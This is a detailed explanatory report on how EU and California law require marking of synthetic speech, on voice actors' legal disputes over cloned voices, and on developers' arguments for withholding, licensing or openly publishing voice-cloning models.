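The EU and California now require developers to mark synthetic speech so that software can recognise it. In the EU, the duty falls on whoever offers a working speech system under their own name, so a developer that publishes only weights may have no such duty. In California, it falls on whoever makes the system, and sites that host weights will have a duty of their own from January 2027. Neither law does much for people whose voices have been copied. They usually have to rely on their contracts or on laws that give people rights over their own voices.

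### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of a system that generates speech to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The provider is the person or company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name, free or for a fee. An American company that sells a reading app in Germany under its own brand would generally count as the provider, even if it bought the speech engine from a supplier.

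The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how regulators should apply the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

Besides marking the speech, the provider must make sure that people who hear it can check it for the mark. The Commission accepts a company's own detector for now, provided it works with other companies' detectors, but eventually wants standard ones that can run on people's own devices. Releasing detectors this way could make the marks easier to defeat, which is why San Roman and colleagues recommended keeping AudioSeal's detector private.

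Providers only have to do what is technically feasible, and they can take cost into account. The feasibility limit matters because no audio watermark has yet survived every kind of distortion in tests. But a small developer cannot call a method infeasible merely because its own team lacks the money or skill to use it.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the amendments that created this grace period. Both groups must now comply. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

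### When a developer publishes only weights

The AI Act exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from Article 50. A developer that gives away a complete speech system must therefore mark its output, just as a company that sells one must.

According to the European Commission, a developer that publishes a model, data set or tool that is not a complete AI system has no duty under Article 50. The Commission only encourages the developer to build marking into the model where feasible and proportionate.

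Mistral AI's Voxtral weights look like a component because someone has to supply the software that runs them. Pocket TTS looks more like a complete system because it comes with a program that reads text aloud from a one-line command. A developer could try to avoid the duty by publishing the weights and leaving the program to someone else. Microsoft's smaller VibeVoice model has ended up in roughly this position, since Microsoft offers the weights and outsiders the code.

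Anyone who modifies an existing system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider of the new version. If a company in Lyon retrains an open speech system and offers it as its own product, it must make sure the new version still marks its speech. The original developer remains responsible only for the original.

A voluntary code of practice may put more pressure on model developers. In spring 2026, the legal publisher Conventus Law reported that the code's second draft required signatories to mark output at the model level, while the Commission's draft guidelines only recommended this. The final guidelines still only recommend it.

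### Relying on another company's mark

A company that builds a speech product can rely on a watermark from the model's developer or a specialist supplier instead of inventing its own, but it must be able to show that the result complies.

Suppose a small company builds an audiobook app with Chatterbox and relies on its PerTh watermark. If the company switches to NVIDIA's package, which did not include watermarking by default, the app will produce unmarked speech. The company would be answerable for that, even though it changed only the package. It would be wise to test the audio its customers receive instead of trusting the model's documentation.

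A manufacturer that licenses an engine can require its supplier by contract to maintain both the watermark and the detector. A company that downloads open weights normally has no such contract, and the developer may stop maintaining the detector at any time.

The Commission accepts weaker marks in some embedded products. Its example is a vehicle navigation system, which mainly gives instructions in a closed environment. Metadata may be enough there if the product has effective technical measures to keep the speech inside it. A carmaker can prevent drivers from exporting audio files, but it cannot stop a passenger from recording the car's loudspeaker with a phone. It is unclear how strictly a regulator would read the requirement that the measures be effective.

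Realistic speech in a specific person's voice needs a mark, except in some communication aids. The Commission lists customised synthetic voices among the technologies that need no mark when they only turn a disabled person's own input into speech. Someone like Jamie Preece can therefore talk to his family without a watermark in every sentence.

The guidelines also discourage marks that identify the user. The Commission thinks providers should not process information about a clip's creator for marking and detection, because of data-protection law. A licensor that wanted to put a device number in every watermark to trace a stolen engine would therefore need another legal justification for the number.

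### Hosts and users in the EU

Article 50 places duties on providers and on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system for professional purposes. A site that only hosts someone else's weights appears to be neither. The European Commission says that platforms that only pass on synthetic content are not deployers, though it strongly encourages them to preserve any marks.

A business that clones a celebrity's voice for an advertisement has to tell the audience that the speech is artificial, but a private person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons does not, even if they post it on social media. The provider of the cloning system still has to mark the clip, so followers could find out it is synthetic if they thought to check.

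Companies that provide voice agents have a separate duty to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The exception becomes harder to use as synthetic voices become more realistic.

### California removes its size threshold

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, originally applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A second bill, AB 853, delayed the act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) contains both texts.

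The threshold was in force for about eight weeks. On 30 September 2026, California enacted a third bill, SB 1000, which removed it with immediate effect. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), the Act now covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, so a student who publishes a small speech model has the same basic duties as OpenAI.

The maker must provide a free tool that lets people check whether its system created or altered a clip, or direct them to another organisation's tool. It must also put a hidden disclosure in the audio, which gives:

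- the maker's name,
- the name and version of the system,
- the date and time,
- a unique identifier, and
- whether the system created the clip or altered it.

The disclosure can contain these details itself or link to a permanent website that has them. Both options are difficult for speech made offline. A mark trained into a model's weights is the same in every clip, so it cannot record the time. AudioSeal's 16 bits are too few to hold the details directly, and a device with no connection cannot register each clip on a website. Metadata has enough room, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that people can remove it, and the Act calls for a disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

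The Act requires disclosures only "to the extent it is technically feasible". A developer of an offline model could argue that this allows a simpler mark, but would find it harder to justify omitting the mark entirely.

### Licensing a system to someone else

SB 1000 also changed what a developer must do when it licenses a system to another company. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), describes a move from revoking licences to a process of notice, repair and reporting.

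| Stage | Before 30 September 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The developer grants a licence | The contract must require the licensee to keep the system able to add disclosures | The developer must tell the licensee about its duties under the Act |
| The developer learns that the licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies | It must revoke the licence within 96 hours | It must end the licensee's permission or send a notice within 72 hours |
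| The licensee hears from the developer | It must stop using the system once the licence is revoked | It has 96 hours from the notice to fix the system or stop using and supplying it, and to report which it did |
| The licensee does neither, or sends no report | Public lawyers can ask a court to stop it | The developer must report it to the state's Attorney General |

Suppose a licensor learns at noon on Monday that a toy company has removed the watermark from its speech engine. The licensor has until noon on Thursday to end the company's permission or send it notice. If it sends the notice at that deadline, the toy company has until noon on the following Monday to restore the watermark or stop using and supplying the engine.

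Four days may be enough to stop shipping new toys, but it is much too short to update toys already in people's homes, some of which may never connect to the internet. SB 1000 extends the duty to copies and modified versions of the system, but it does not specify what a company should do about copies that its customers own.

The developer does not have to monitor or investigate its licensees. This suits companies that license on-device engines, but it also means a licensee who removes a watermark may face no consequences until a third party checks the audio and tells the developer.

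Developers of open-weight models can comply with SB 1000 more easily than with the original Act, SB 942. A developer that used the MIT licence could not have carried out the revocation SB 942 required, but SB 1000 lets it send a notice instead. It has to act only against an "identifiable" licensee, so Microsoft might have to notify a company that sold a VibeVoice app without disclosures, but it could not notify someone who downloaded the model anonymously.

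### Sites that host weights

From 1 January 2027, a platform that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer a system that does not add the required disclosures. AB 853 introduced this rule, and SB 1000 did not change it.

*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an analysis written before the bill became law, argues that the rule will cover Hugging Face, GitHub, a project's own download page and a university's backup copy. The rule sets no minimum size. The analysis notes that the definition of a hosting platform is ungrammatical, referring to weights made available for download "by a resident of the state", which leaves some doubt about exactly what it covers.

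This rule deals more directly than any other rule in either place with copies that the original developer no longer controls. From January, California could act against a site that hosted a third party's copy of VibeVoice if the site knew that the copy did not add disclosures, and the MIT licence would not be a defence.

The word "knowingly" may limit the rule considerably. The rule does not require hosts to test the models that people upload, so a host might act only after a complaint. It is also unclear how the rule applies when the weights are on one page and the program that adds the watermark is on another.

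Starting on the same date, AB 853 also prohibits large online platforms from knowingly removing standard provenance data from content. The rule covers social media and file-sharing sites with more than two million monthly users but not telecommunications services, so it doesn't apply to a scam call over an ordinary phone line.

The table compares the main duties. It leaves out the exceptions and each law's rules on fraud and privacy.

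| Who | EU, Article 50 | California, AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes only weights | No duty to mark, only encouragement | Probably has to add disclosures and provide a checking tool |
| Company that builds the model into its own product | Must mark the speech and make it detectable | Must fix or stop using a system that no longer complies, once notified |
| Site that hosts weights | Apparently none | From 2027, must not knowingly offer a system that adds no disclosures |
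| Business that uses the speech | Must disclose deepfakes | None as an ordinary user |
| Private user | None for purely personal use | None |

Users can still be liable under other laws. For example, Steve Kramer's fine for the fake Biden robocalls did not depend on who had made the voice model or where it ran.

### Penalties and assistive technology

California can seek $5,000 for each violation of the Act, and each day that a developer is in violation counts separately. A developer whose synthetic speech went unmarked for 30 days could owe $150,000. The daily rule does not mention sites that host model weights, so they may face smaller penalties.

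Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 1 January 2029. SB 1000 sets a penalty of $50,000 a day for a developer that falsely claims this exemption.

From 2029, the hidden disclosure will also have to show whether the system is mainly assistive technology. A bank that detected the disclosure could then see that a caller with a synthetic voice might be disabled, and would have a reason not to treat them as a fraudster. But anyone else who checked a recording of the caller could learn the same thing.

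### Liability for the tool itself

Marking laws require developers to label speech, but a few other laws can make them liable for supplying the tool at all. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people rights over their voices, including imitations of them. People can sue under the Act if someone distributes software or provides a service whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without authorisation.

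The Act applies to both hosted and downloadable tools, but it is difficult to say what counts as a tool's primary purpose. A file that makes a speech model imitate one famous singer seems an obvious target. A general model such as Pocket TTS can clone anyone's voice, with or without consent, and its developer would argue that unauthorised copying is not its primary purpose.

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act, as reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create liability for products and services designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. This would cover a website that offered ready-made clones of ten named actors, but exclude most general voice-cloning models. Online services would also have to remove unauthorised replicas after receiving a valid notice.

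China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to the services people use to make and share content. Providers of AI-generation services must put an audible cue in synthetic audio that could mislead people, as well as a hidden label in the file's metadata. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and check their labelling. These checks can cover a speech app before anyone installs it, even if the app later works offline.

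The Chinese rules apply less clearly to bare model weights, because their main duties fall on service providers. A provider may give a user audio without the audible cue if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a record for at least six months. A hosted service can easily do this, but the developer of an offline model would not know that the user had made the audio. China also prohibits tools for maliciously removing labels, so a person who publishes such a tool could be answerable even without having generated any speech.

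### When a recording reaches another company

Marking speech does not settle whether a company had the right to use the voice. Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, recorded thousands of sentences in about 2018 for what she understood to be translation work by a Chinese research institute. In late 2020, TikTok began using her voice to read captions aloud. She sued TikTok in New York in May 2021, alleging that it had never asked her permission.

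TikTok replaced the voice within weeks, and the two sides settled in September 2021 without publishing the terms. The court therefore never decided whether anyone had the right to pass her recordings on to TikTok.

TikTok could change the voice quickly because it controlled the feature in its own app. If a manufacturer had put Standing's voice into devices that worked offline, some of those devices would probably have kept it, like the unconnected cars in the earlier example. A hosted service can check whether a customer has consent, but hosting would not have prevented this dispute because the company running the service had chosen the voice.

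The Beijing Internet Court ruled on a similar chain of companies in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave the recordings to a software company. The software company turned them into a synthetic voice, which an app then offered to its users. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others make an AI version of the actor's voice. It ordered the media and software companies to pay her 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000. It found the businesses further down the chain not to be at fault and did not order them to pay damages.

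### The voice on ScotRail's trains

In May 2025 the Scottish voice-over artist Gayanne Potter said ScotRail, Scotland's publicly owned train operator, was using a synthetic version of her voice for announcements. ScotRail had obtained the voice, which it called Iona, from ReadSpeaker. Potter had recorded for ReadSpeaker in 2021 but said she understood the recordings were for uses such as accessibility and e-learning. ReadSpeaker replied that it had already addressed her concerns through her lawyer.

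The dispute was about the scope of Potter's agreement with ReadSpeaker, since nobody denied that she had made the recordings. ScotRail was ReadSpeaker's customer and had no contract with her. After widespread publicity and criticism from politicians, ScotRail replaced the Iona voice with one based on an employee of its own. That change did not establish whether ReadSpeaker had broken the agreement.

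A hosted model would probably have made little difference to Potter. ReadSpeaker could have switched off a hosted voice at once, but it had no reason to because it believed it had the right to supply the voice. ScotRail could replace the voice on its own trains regardless of where the engine ran. Potter needed a court order or the agreement of one of the two companies, and a faster way to switch off the voice would not have helped her get either.

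### What the court decided in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two American voice actors, allege that people working for the voice company Lovo hired them through the freelance website Fiverr. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. They say they were told his recordings were for academic research and hers for test radio scripts. They allege that Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

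In July 2025 a federal judge in New York decided which of the plaintiffs' claims could continue, but did not decide whether their allegations were true.

| Claim | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Lovo broke its agreement about how it would use the recordings | Continued |
| Lovo used their voices commercially without consent, under New York's civil-rights law | Continued |
| Lovo misled consumers, under New York law | Continued |
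| Lovo used Sage's actual recordings without permission | Continued under copyright law |
| The clones' speech infringed copyright in the recordings | Dismissed |
| Training the model infringed copyright | Dismissed as too vaguely argued |
| Lovo misled people about the actors' connection with its product, under federal trademark law | Dismissed |

The copyright result matters most for other performers. US copyright in a sound recording protects the recording itself but does not stop someone from imitating its sound. A clone speaks new sentences, so it can sound exactly like Sage without copying any part of her recording. However, the judge accepted that New York's law on commercial use of a person's voice can cover a digital clone.

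Lovo is a hosted service, so it could disable both voices and probably count how often customers had used them. Those counts could help a court calculate damages. If Lovo had instead published the clones for download, the actors could have made much the same claims, but winning would not have removed the copies already downloaded. They would also have struggled to show how many people had used their voices.

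### Limiting future uses

People whose voices are recorded have a much stronger position if the contract names the permitted uses, because they can then point to a breach. Since January 2025, California and New York have made some vague contracts about digital replicas unenforceable. The rules apply when the replica would do work the performer could have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate for them.

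The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would go further and require a living adult's licence to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. A licence for a car voice could therefore expire while the cars were still on the road.

None of these rules automatically binds a company that gets the voice from the original customer. A performer who wants to control sublicensing therefore needs the first contract to forbid it, or to require every later company to accept the same limits. She also needs the right to find out who those companies are. Standing and Potter could object only after recognising their own voices in public.

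Withdrawing permission to use a voice is harder. In the EU and the UK, people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, including voice recordings that identify them. But this right applies only when the company relies on consent as its legal basis. If the company relies on a contract with the performer instead, she may have to wait until the contract ends or prove that the company broke it. Withdrawing consent also does not make earlier uses unlawful.

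## How have developers argued for holding back, licensing or publishing their models?

Developers who held back voice-cloning models argued that society needed time to prepare, while those who published them argued that researchers needed the models to build defences. There is little evidence that banks used the extra time well, or that published models have helped defenders more than fraudsters. By 2026, people could download so many cloning models that one more in English probably adds little risk, but the first model to work well in another language may add much more.

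### Microsoft and Meta keep their models private

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. On the project's page, Microsoft warned that people might use it to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI tool to wow and annoy us* noted that the company had not shared the code. When VALL-E 2 followed in June 2024, Microsoft called it "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put it in a product or give the public access.

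Meta gave fuller reasons for a similar decision in June 2023, when it published a paper and audio samples for its Voicebox model but withheld the model and code. The company argued in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) that researchers should share their work so that others can build on it, but that the model could do harm in the wrong hands. Meta also built a classifier to tell Voicebox's speech from real recordings.

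Under this compromise, a detailed paper still helps other people build their own version. In 2023, the programmer Feiteng Li published unofficial code for VALL-E. Meta could reply that somebody still has to train the model before it can clone a voice, and that Voicebox's training took more than 50,000 hours of recorded speech. Few fraudsters would do that much work. But only one capable team has to do it and publish the weights, so withholding a model while publishing the method mostly just delays others from getting a similar one.

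### OpenAI's case for a delay

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second sample, in late 2022. It began testing cloning privately with a few partners about a year later and announced the results in March 2024. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) makes roughly this argument:

1. Convincing copies of people's voices carry serious risks, especially in an election year.
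2. Banks, lawmakers and the public can prepare for these risks if they have a warning and some time.
3. Meanwhile, a small group of trusted partners can show which uses are valuable and which safeguards work.
4. OpenAI should therefore "preview but not widely release" the model.

The partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how the partners used the model, which is much easier with a few known companies than with thousands of new accounts.

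One of OpenAI's partners, the American health system Lifespan, used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Her doctors took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. Because of the delay, other patients could not get the same help from OpenAI, though some could use a competitor such as ElevenLabs.

The main difficulty for OpenAI's argument is that its competitor ElevenLabs had already offered voice cloning to the public for more than a year. Paul Carpenter had used it to fake President Biden's voice. Banks that needed time to prepare already faced the risk of cloned voices, whatever OpenAI did with its own model.

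OpenAI could reply that its announcement was valuable as a warning. The company had been demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, and a public refusal to release a product attracts more attention than a private briefing. Warning people is a good reason to demonstrate the model but a weaker reason to withhold it.

### What became of OpenAI's aims

OpenAI named four changes that it wanted to encourage. The table compares them with the position in late 2026.

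| What OpenAI wanted in 2024 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Banks stop relying on voice to protect accounts | Some still use it, often with a second check |
| Governments explore policies to protect people's voices | Several US states have laws, but the federal NO FAKES Act is only a proposal |
| The public learns what AI can do, including deception | Hard to measure |
| Companies adopt ways to trace where audio came from | The EU and California require marks, but no public detector reads all of them |

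OpenAI's announcement asked banks to phase out voice authentication. Two months later, Bank of Ireland moved to introduce it. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* reported that the voice checks were part of a €34 million upgrade and that the bank expected them to reduce both fraud and waiting times.

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that it was "crazy" for financial institutions to still accept a voiceprint. "AI has fully defeated that," he said, according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). The issue was still unresolved in October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026) asked Italian banks how they were protecting their voice-recognition systems from clones.

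Some banks are working on a compromise that combines voice with a PIN or a security question, according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. This is much safer than voice alone, because a fraudster with a perfect clone still needs the PIN. But the PIN then provides most of the security, and the voice check may give staff more confidence in a caller than it should.

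OpenAI now sells custom voices to selected customers, though banks have not finished phasing out voice authentication. It promotes them as a way for a company to speak in its "unique brand voice". This does not break a promise, because in 2024 OpenAI said only that it would make a more informed decision later. It also said then that any wide release should check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part, and it now requires a consent recording. OpenAI has kept its preference for selected customers, but its argument about giving society time seems to have had little influence on when sales began.

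### VoiceCraft's case for publishing

On 21 March 2024, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, a team from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand released a model that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Its paper, *VoiceCraft* (2024), acknowledges that criminals could use the model for impersonation and fraud, but argues for publishing the code and weights anyway:

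1. Researchers need to understand voice-cloning models to develop defences against them.
2. If many researchers can run a model themselves, they will find its weaknesses and develop countermeasures faster.
3. These countermeasures will prevent more harm than the published model causes.
4. The team should therefore publish the model.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which the paper does not state and which is the easiest to doubt. A fraudster can use a new model on the day of its release, but a countermeasure does not help until someone has invented it, tested it and persuaded a bank or phone company to install it.

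A supporter of publishing could reply that fraudsters will get good cloning models eventually, so researchers should have them as early as possible. This is reasonable if another team is about to publish a similar model, but much less convincing if the model is well ahead of all others, because releasing it then gives fraudsters a new ability.

Before VoiceCraft, people could already download XTTS v2, a voice-cloning model that the company Coqui published in 2023. In VoiceCraft's own tests, listeners rated how closely 80 generated clips resembled the original speaker, on a scale of 1 to 5. VoiceCraft scored 4.34, XTTS v2 3.44 and real recordings 4.44. The gap in naturalness was smaller, with VoiceCraft at 4.17 and XTTS v2 at 3.96. Because VoiceCraft imitated speakers considerably more closely than what was already available, its team could not assume that the extra risk was negligible.

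### Have defenders gained?

The VoiceCraft team said it was working on watermarks and detectors for synthetic speech. That is evidence of good intentions, but the argument for publishing the model depends on evidence that doing so improved defences.

Kapoor and colleagues list 11 studies that used open models, on subjects including watermarks, security attacks and privacy. These studies show that access to weights makes some research possible. But the models all generate text, so the studies provide little evidence about defences against cloned voices.

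Open release has clearly helped people who build better speech synthesis models. In *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, Arata and Kurihara (2026) describe a voice-cloning model that combines a language model from Google, a published audio codec and another team's method for controlling the length of speech. They could also compare it directly with four other downloadable models. Without this earlier work, they would have had to build much more themselves.

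Developers of detectors can also train them on speech from downloaded models, yet detectors still struggle with fakes from social media. Open release may still have helped, since detectors might have been even worse without it. A fair test would be to train the same detector with and without examples from a newly published model, then compare the results on recordings from real frauds. Researchers would then have to weigh any improvement against the frauds the model had made possible.

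Banks have also been slow to use what researchers develop. More than two years after VoiceCraft's release, the ABA Banking Journal (August 2026) described American banks as "exploring" tools that analyse callers' voices in real time. Banks typically use these tools as one layer of a larger system.

A developer can help detector researchers without publishing a cloning model. Meta kept its Voicebox model private but built a classifier to detect the model's speech. Outsiders could not test the classifier as freely as they could have with public weights. Such testing matters because a classifier for Voicebox speech later mistook some processed recordings of real people for synthetic speech. A developer could also publish thousands of generated clips, or give the weights to selected researchers under contract. These options would provide training examples without giving fraudsters a cloning tool,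 though they would not support every kind of research.

### Research access and control

Kapoor and colleagues make a broader case for open weights. Companies often retire hosted models, so scientists cannot repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters can also block legitimate research. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it alone decides what the model may do, whereas people with the weights can adapt it to their own needs.

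These advantages matter for voice synthesis. Researchers studying how well people recognise cloned voices need the same model to be available next year. A community whose language no company supports can adapt published weights. A person who depends on a synthetic voice need not worry that the provider will close the service.

But spreading control among everyone who runs a model gives none to the people whose voices they copy. A woman whose former partner clones her voice on a home computer has less recourse than if he had used a hosted service, which she could ask to delete the clone. The argument about sharing power is therefore stronger for models with preset voices than for models that can copy anyone's voice.

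Kapoor and colleagues also point out limits to the benefits. Weights alone are not enough for some research, such as tracing a model's biases to its training data. Open models can increase competition among companies that build products, but probably do little to reduce the power of the few companies that supply computer chips.

### Does an equivalent make withholding pointless?

The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* argued that OpenAI's caution no longer made sense because anyone could download VoiceCraft and clone a voice without Voice Engine. The article compared the episode to 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld its language model GPT-2, and added that one company should not decide how everyone may use such technology.

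The argument works only if VoiceCraft and Voice Engine are equivalent for someone who wants to misuse them, and nobody had shown this. VoiceCraft sometimes produced long silences and scratching sounds, so its team generated several versions of a sentence and chose among the shorter ones. Users also had to install VoiceCraft, whereas OpenAI could have offered Voice Engine to millions of people who already used ChatGPT.

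When Carpenter made the fake Biden recording in January 2024, he used ElevenLabs even though XTTS v2 was already free to download, which shows how much the convenience of a hosted service matters. ElevenLabs also supports The Decoder's argument better than VoiceCraft does, because it was a much closer equivalent to Voice Engine, and a fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could have used it for a few dollars.

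Withholding can also work better when several developers do it. One company that holds back while its competitors publish may achieve little, but if every company publishes for that reason, together they will cause the outcome that each calls inevitable. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all withheld voice-cloning models in 2023, but a downloadable model that gave a very close likeness still arrived 14 months after VALL-E. Their restraint may have delayed such a model, but evidently not for long.

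### The marginal risk of cloning models in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues propose a more careful way to judge such claims, a six-step framework for assessing how much a release adds to existing risk. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete analysis. Among the seven, Ovadya and Whittlestone's 2019 study of voice cloning clearly described the threat and its own assumptions but only partly covered the other four steps.

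The table applies the framework to a scammer who phones a parent, pretending to be their child in an emergency.

| Step | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | One person with a laptop, a phone and a short recording of the child |
| How large is the risk without open models? | Already serious, because some hosted services ask for little proof of consent |
| What defences exist without them? | Consent checks at some services, and parents who call the child back |
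| What do open models add? | Cloning that no company can refuse, record or stop |
| How easily can people defend themselves? | Calling back works against any model, but detectors need updates |
| What is uncertain? | How many scams use a clone, and which tools made them |

It is very uncertain whether open weights have made impersonation easier. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees to a caller who sounded exactly like an acquaintance. India recorded about 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025 but has no separate national figure for voice cloning. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the bank Fideuram. Large losses like this show that impersonation is profitable, but they do not show whether open weights contributed.

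McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that companies including Pindrop are adding identity checks that continue throughout a call. These could protect a bank better than a single check at the start, but they will not help a parent who answers an ordinary phone.

The marginal risk of open models also depends on the hosted services they are compared with. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted services are safe, so a fair comparison uses the safeguards those services actually have. In 2024, when Speechify would clone a politician's voice on request, a downloadable model gave a fraudster little that Speechify did not. Now that Speechify's API checks for consent, a fraudster it rejects has more reason to download a model. Better safeguards on hosted services therefore increase the marginal risk of open models as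 a group, even if the open models stay the same.

### The first release and the tenth

Suppose hosted services turn away 1,000 fraudsters. The first good downloadable model lets 300 of them clone a voice. The tenth is slightly easier to install and helps another 20 who could not use the earlier ones. The first model's release has added 15 times as much risk as the tenth's, even if the tenth model is better.

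This supports the developer of the tenth model, with two qualifications. First, if each of the nine later models helps another 20 fraudsters, together they help 180, even though every developer could truthfully say its own contribution was small. Second, existing models also reduce the benefits of a new one. A hospital that can already choose among nine cloning models gains little from a tenth, so a developer cannot count the full value of voice cloning as a benefit of its own release.

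A late release can still be the first in some important respect. T5Gemma-TTS, published in April 2026, is an example because its effect depends on the victim's language. Arata and Kurihara compared it with older downloadable models on 100 sentences in each of six languages. The table shows speaker similarity (higher means a closer likeness) and the share of words in English, or characters in Japanese, that a speech recogniser got wrong.

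| Model | Similarity, English | Errors, English | Similarity, Japanese | Errors, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS v2 (2023) | 0.64 | 5% | 0.62 | 18% |
| F5-TTS (2024) | 0.71 | Over 100% | 0.64 | Over 100% |
| T5Gemma-TTS (2026) | 0.61 | 13% | 0.68 | 13% |

Error rates can exceed 100% when the recogniser outputs many extra words or characters. For an English-speaking victim, T5Gemma-TTS adds almost nothing to what was already possible, since a model from 2023 gave a similar likeness and clearer speech. Its English result may even overstate its performance, because some of the test material overlaps with its training data. For a Japanese-speaking victim, it gives a closer likeness than XTTS v2 and probably makes fewer mistakes.

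A model's speed also affects its risk. T5Gemma-TTS takes between 0.8 and 2 seconds to generate one second of speech, so it suits a prepared voicemail better than a live conversation. ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a phone, so it may add more to the risk of live scam calls, even though many people had already published cloning models.

The framework makes vague claims easier to check. For example, the argument that "similar models already exist" is useful only if the developer says which models, in which languages, and how hard they are to use. But the framework is not enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues note that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

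### The case for licensing offline engines

Companies that license speech engines for cars, phones and medical devices have seldom set out a full argument for doing so, but their terms imply one. Microsoft reviews each applicant for its embedded voices, and ReadSpeaker specifies by contract which product may use its engine. The argument is that a licensor can reasonably supply an engine without monitoring its output if the licensor knows its customers and can enforce its contracts, and if the engine can speak only in approved voices.

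One objection to licensing is that a licensor cannot enforce a contract against a breach it never discovers. Kapoor and colleagues divide models into open and closed, and by their definition a licensed engine is closed because the public cannot download it. But it shares two of the five properties they associate with open models, because it runs on the user's hardware and the developer cannot monitor it. The licensor also cannot withdraw it from every device, since some never connect to the internet.

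A licensor of preset voices can reasonably reply that it has little need to know every sentence its engine produces, because the engine cannot imitate a stranger. Monitoring would also take away the privacy that many customers are paying for.

This reply fails if the engine can clone new voices. Identifying the customer helps when the customer is the likely wrongdoer, but when a cloning engine is built into a consumer product, the likely wrongdoer is someone the licensor has never vetted. The argument for licensing such an engine therefore also depends on a consent check stopping most misuse.

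### Leaving safeguards to somebody else

Recent papers on cloning models often acknowledge that licences have limits. *AudioCALM* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba that generates speech, music and other sounds. Its developers planned to release it under a research licence that bans cloning without consent, impersonation, harassment and fraud. But they "do not claim that license clauses alone are sufficient" against a determined adversary, and consider other researchers' work on detection and provenance a necessary complement.

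This is more honest than presenting a licence as a barrier, but it makes the safety of the release depend on tools that other people have to build and that do not yet work reliably. Liu and colleagues add that their paper creates no new targets for cloning, because they tested the model only on voices from public data sets. That protects the people in the tests, but the people at risk are those whose recordings users will supply later.

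AudioCALM uses a separate speaker encoder to describe the voice it should copy, but leaving the encoder out of a release would probably not stop users from copying voices. Liu and colleagues say that all the ready-made models they used are public, which presumably includes the encoder, so a user could download it from its original source and put it back. Leaving the encoder out worked for Mistral AI because the company had not published it elsewhere.

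Arata and Kurihara published the weights of T5Gemma-TTS so that other researchers could reproduce their results. They put more responsibility on the companies that use the model, urging anyone who builds a product with it to consider adding watermarks, checking that the speaker has consented and limiting deployment. *Speak, Edit, Repeat* (2025), an earlier paper on a speech-editing model, also encourages others to add watermarks or authentication.

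This division of work makes sense because a company building an audiobook app knows its users much better than the model's developer does and can design a consent check to suit them. The company is also identifiable and has legal duties, including the EU's requirement to mark synthetic speech. But a fraudster can run the published model directly, with no app company involved to add the missing safeguards.

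Two further papers, both from November 2026, gave the problem only a few sentences. *RSE-TTS* (2026) says deployment should require consent and authorisation for the recordings. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns of impersonation, unauthorised cloning and attempts to fool voice identification. Such warnings help a careful developer who reads the paper but do not change what the model will do.

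Some researchers still withhold their models and recordings. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026) studies how to choose the best recording of a person for cloning. Its team released no voice models or speakers' recordings and kept all the synthetic speech internal. This protects the people in the study, though the published method could still help someone who already has a cloning model choose better samples.

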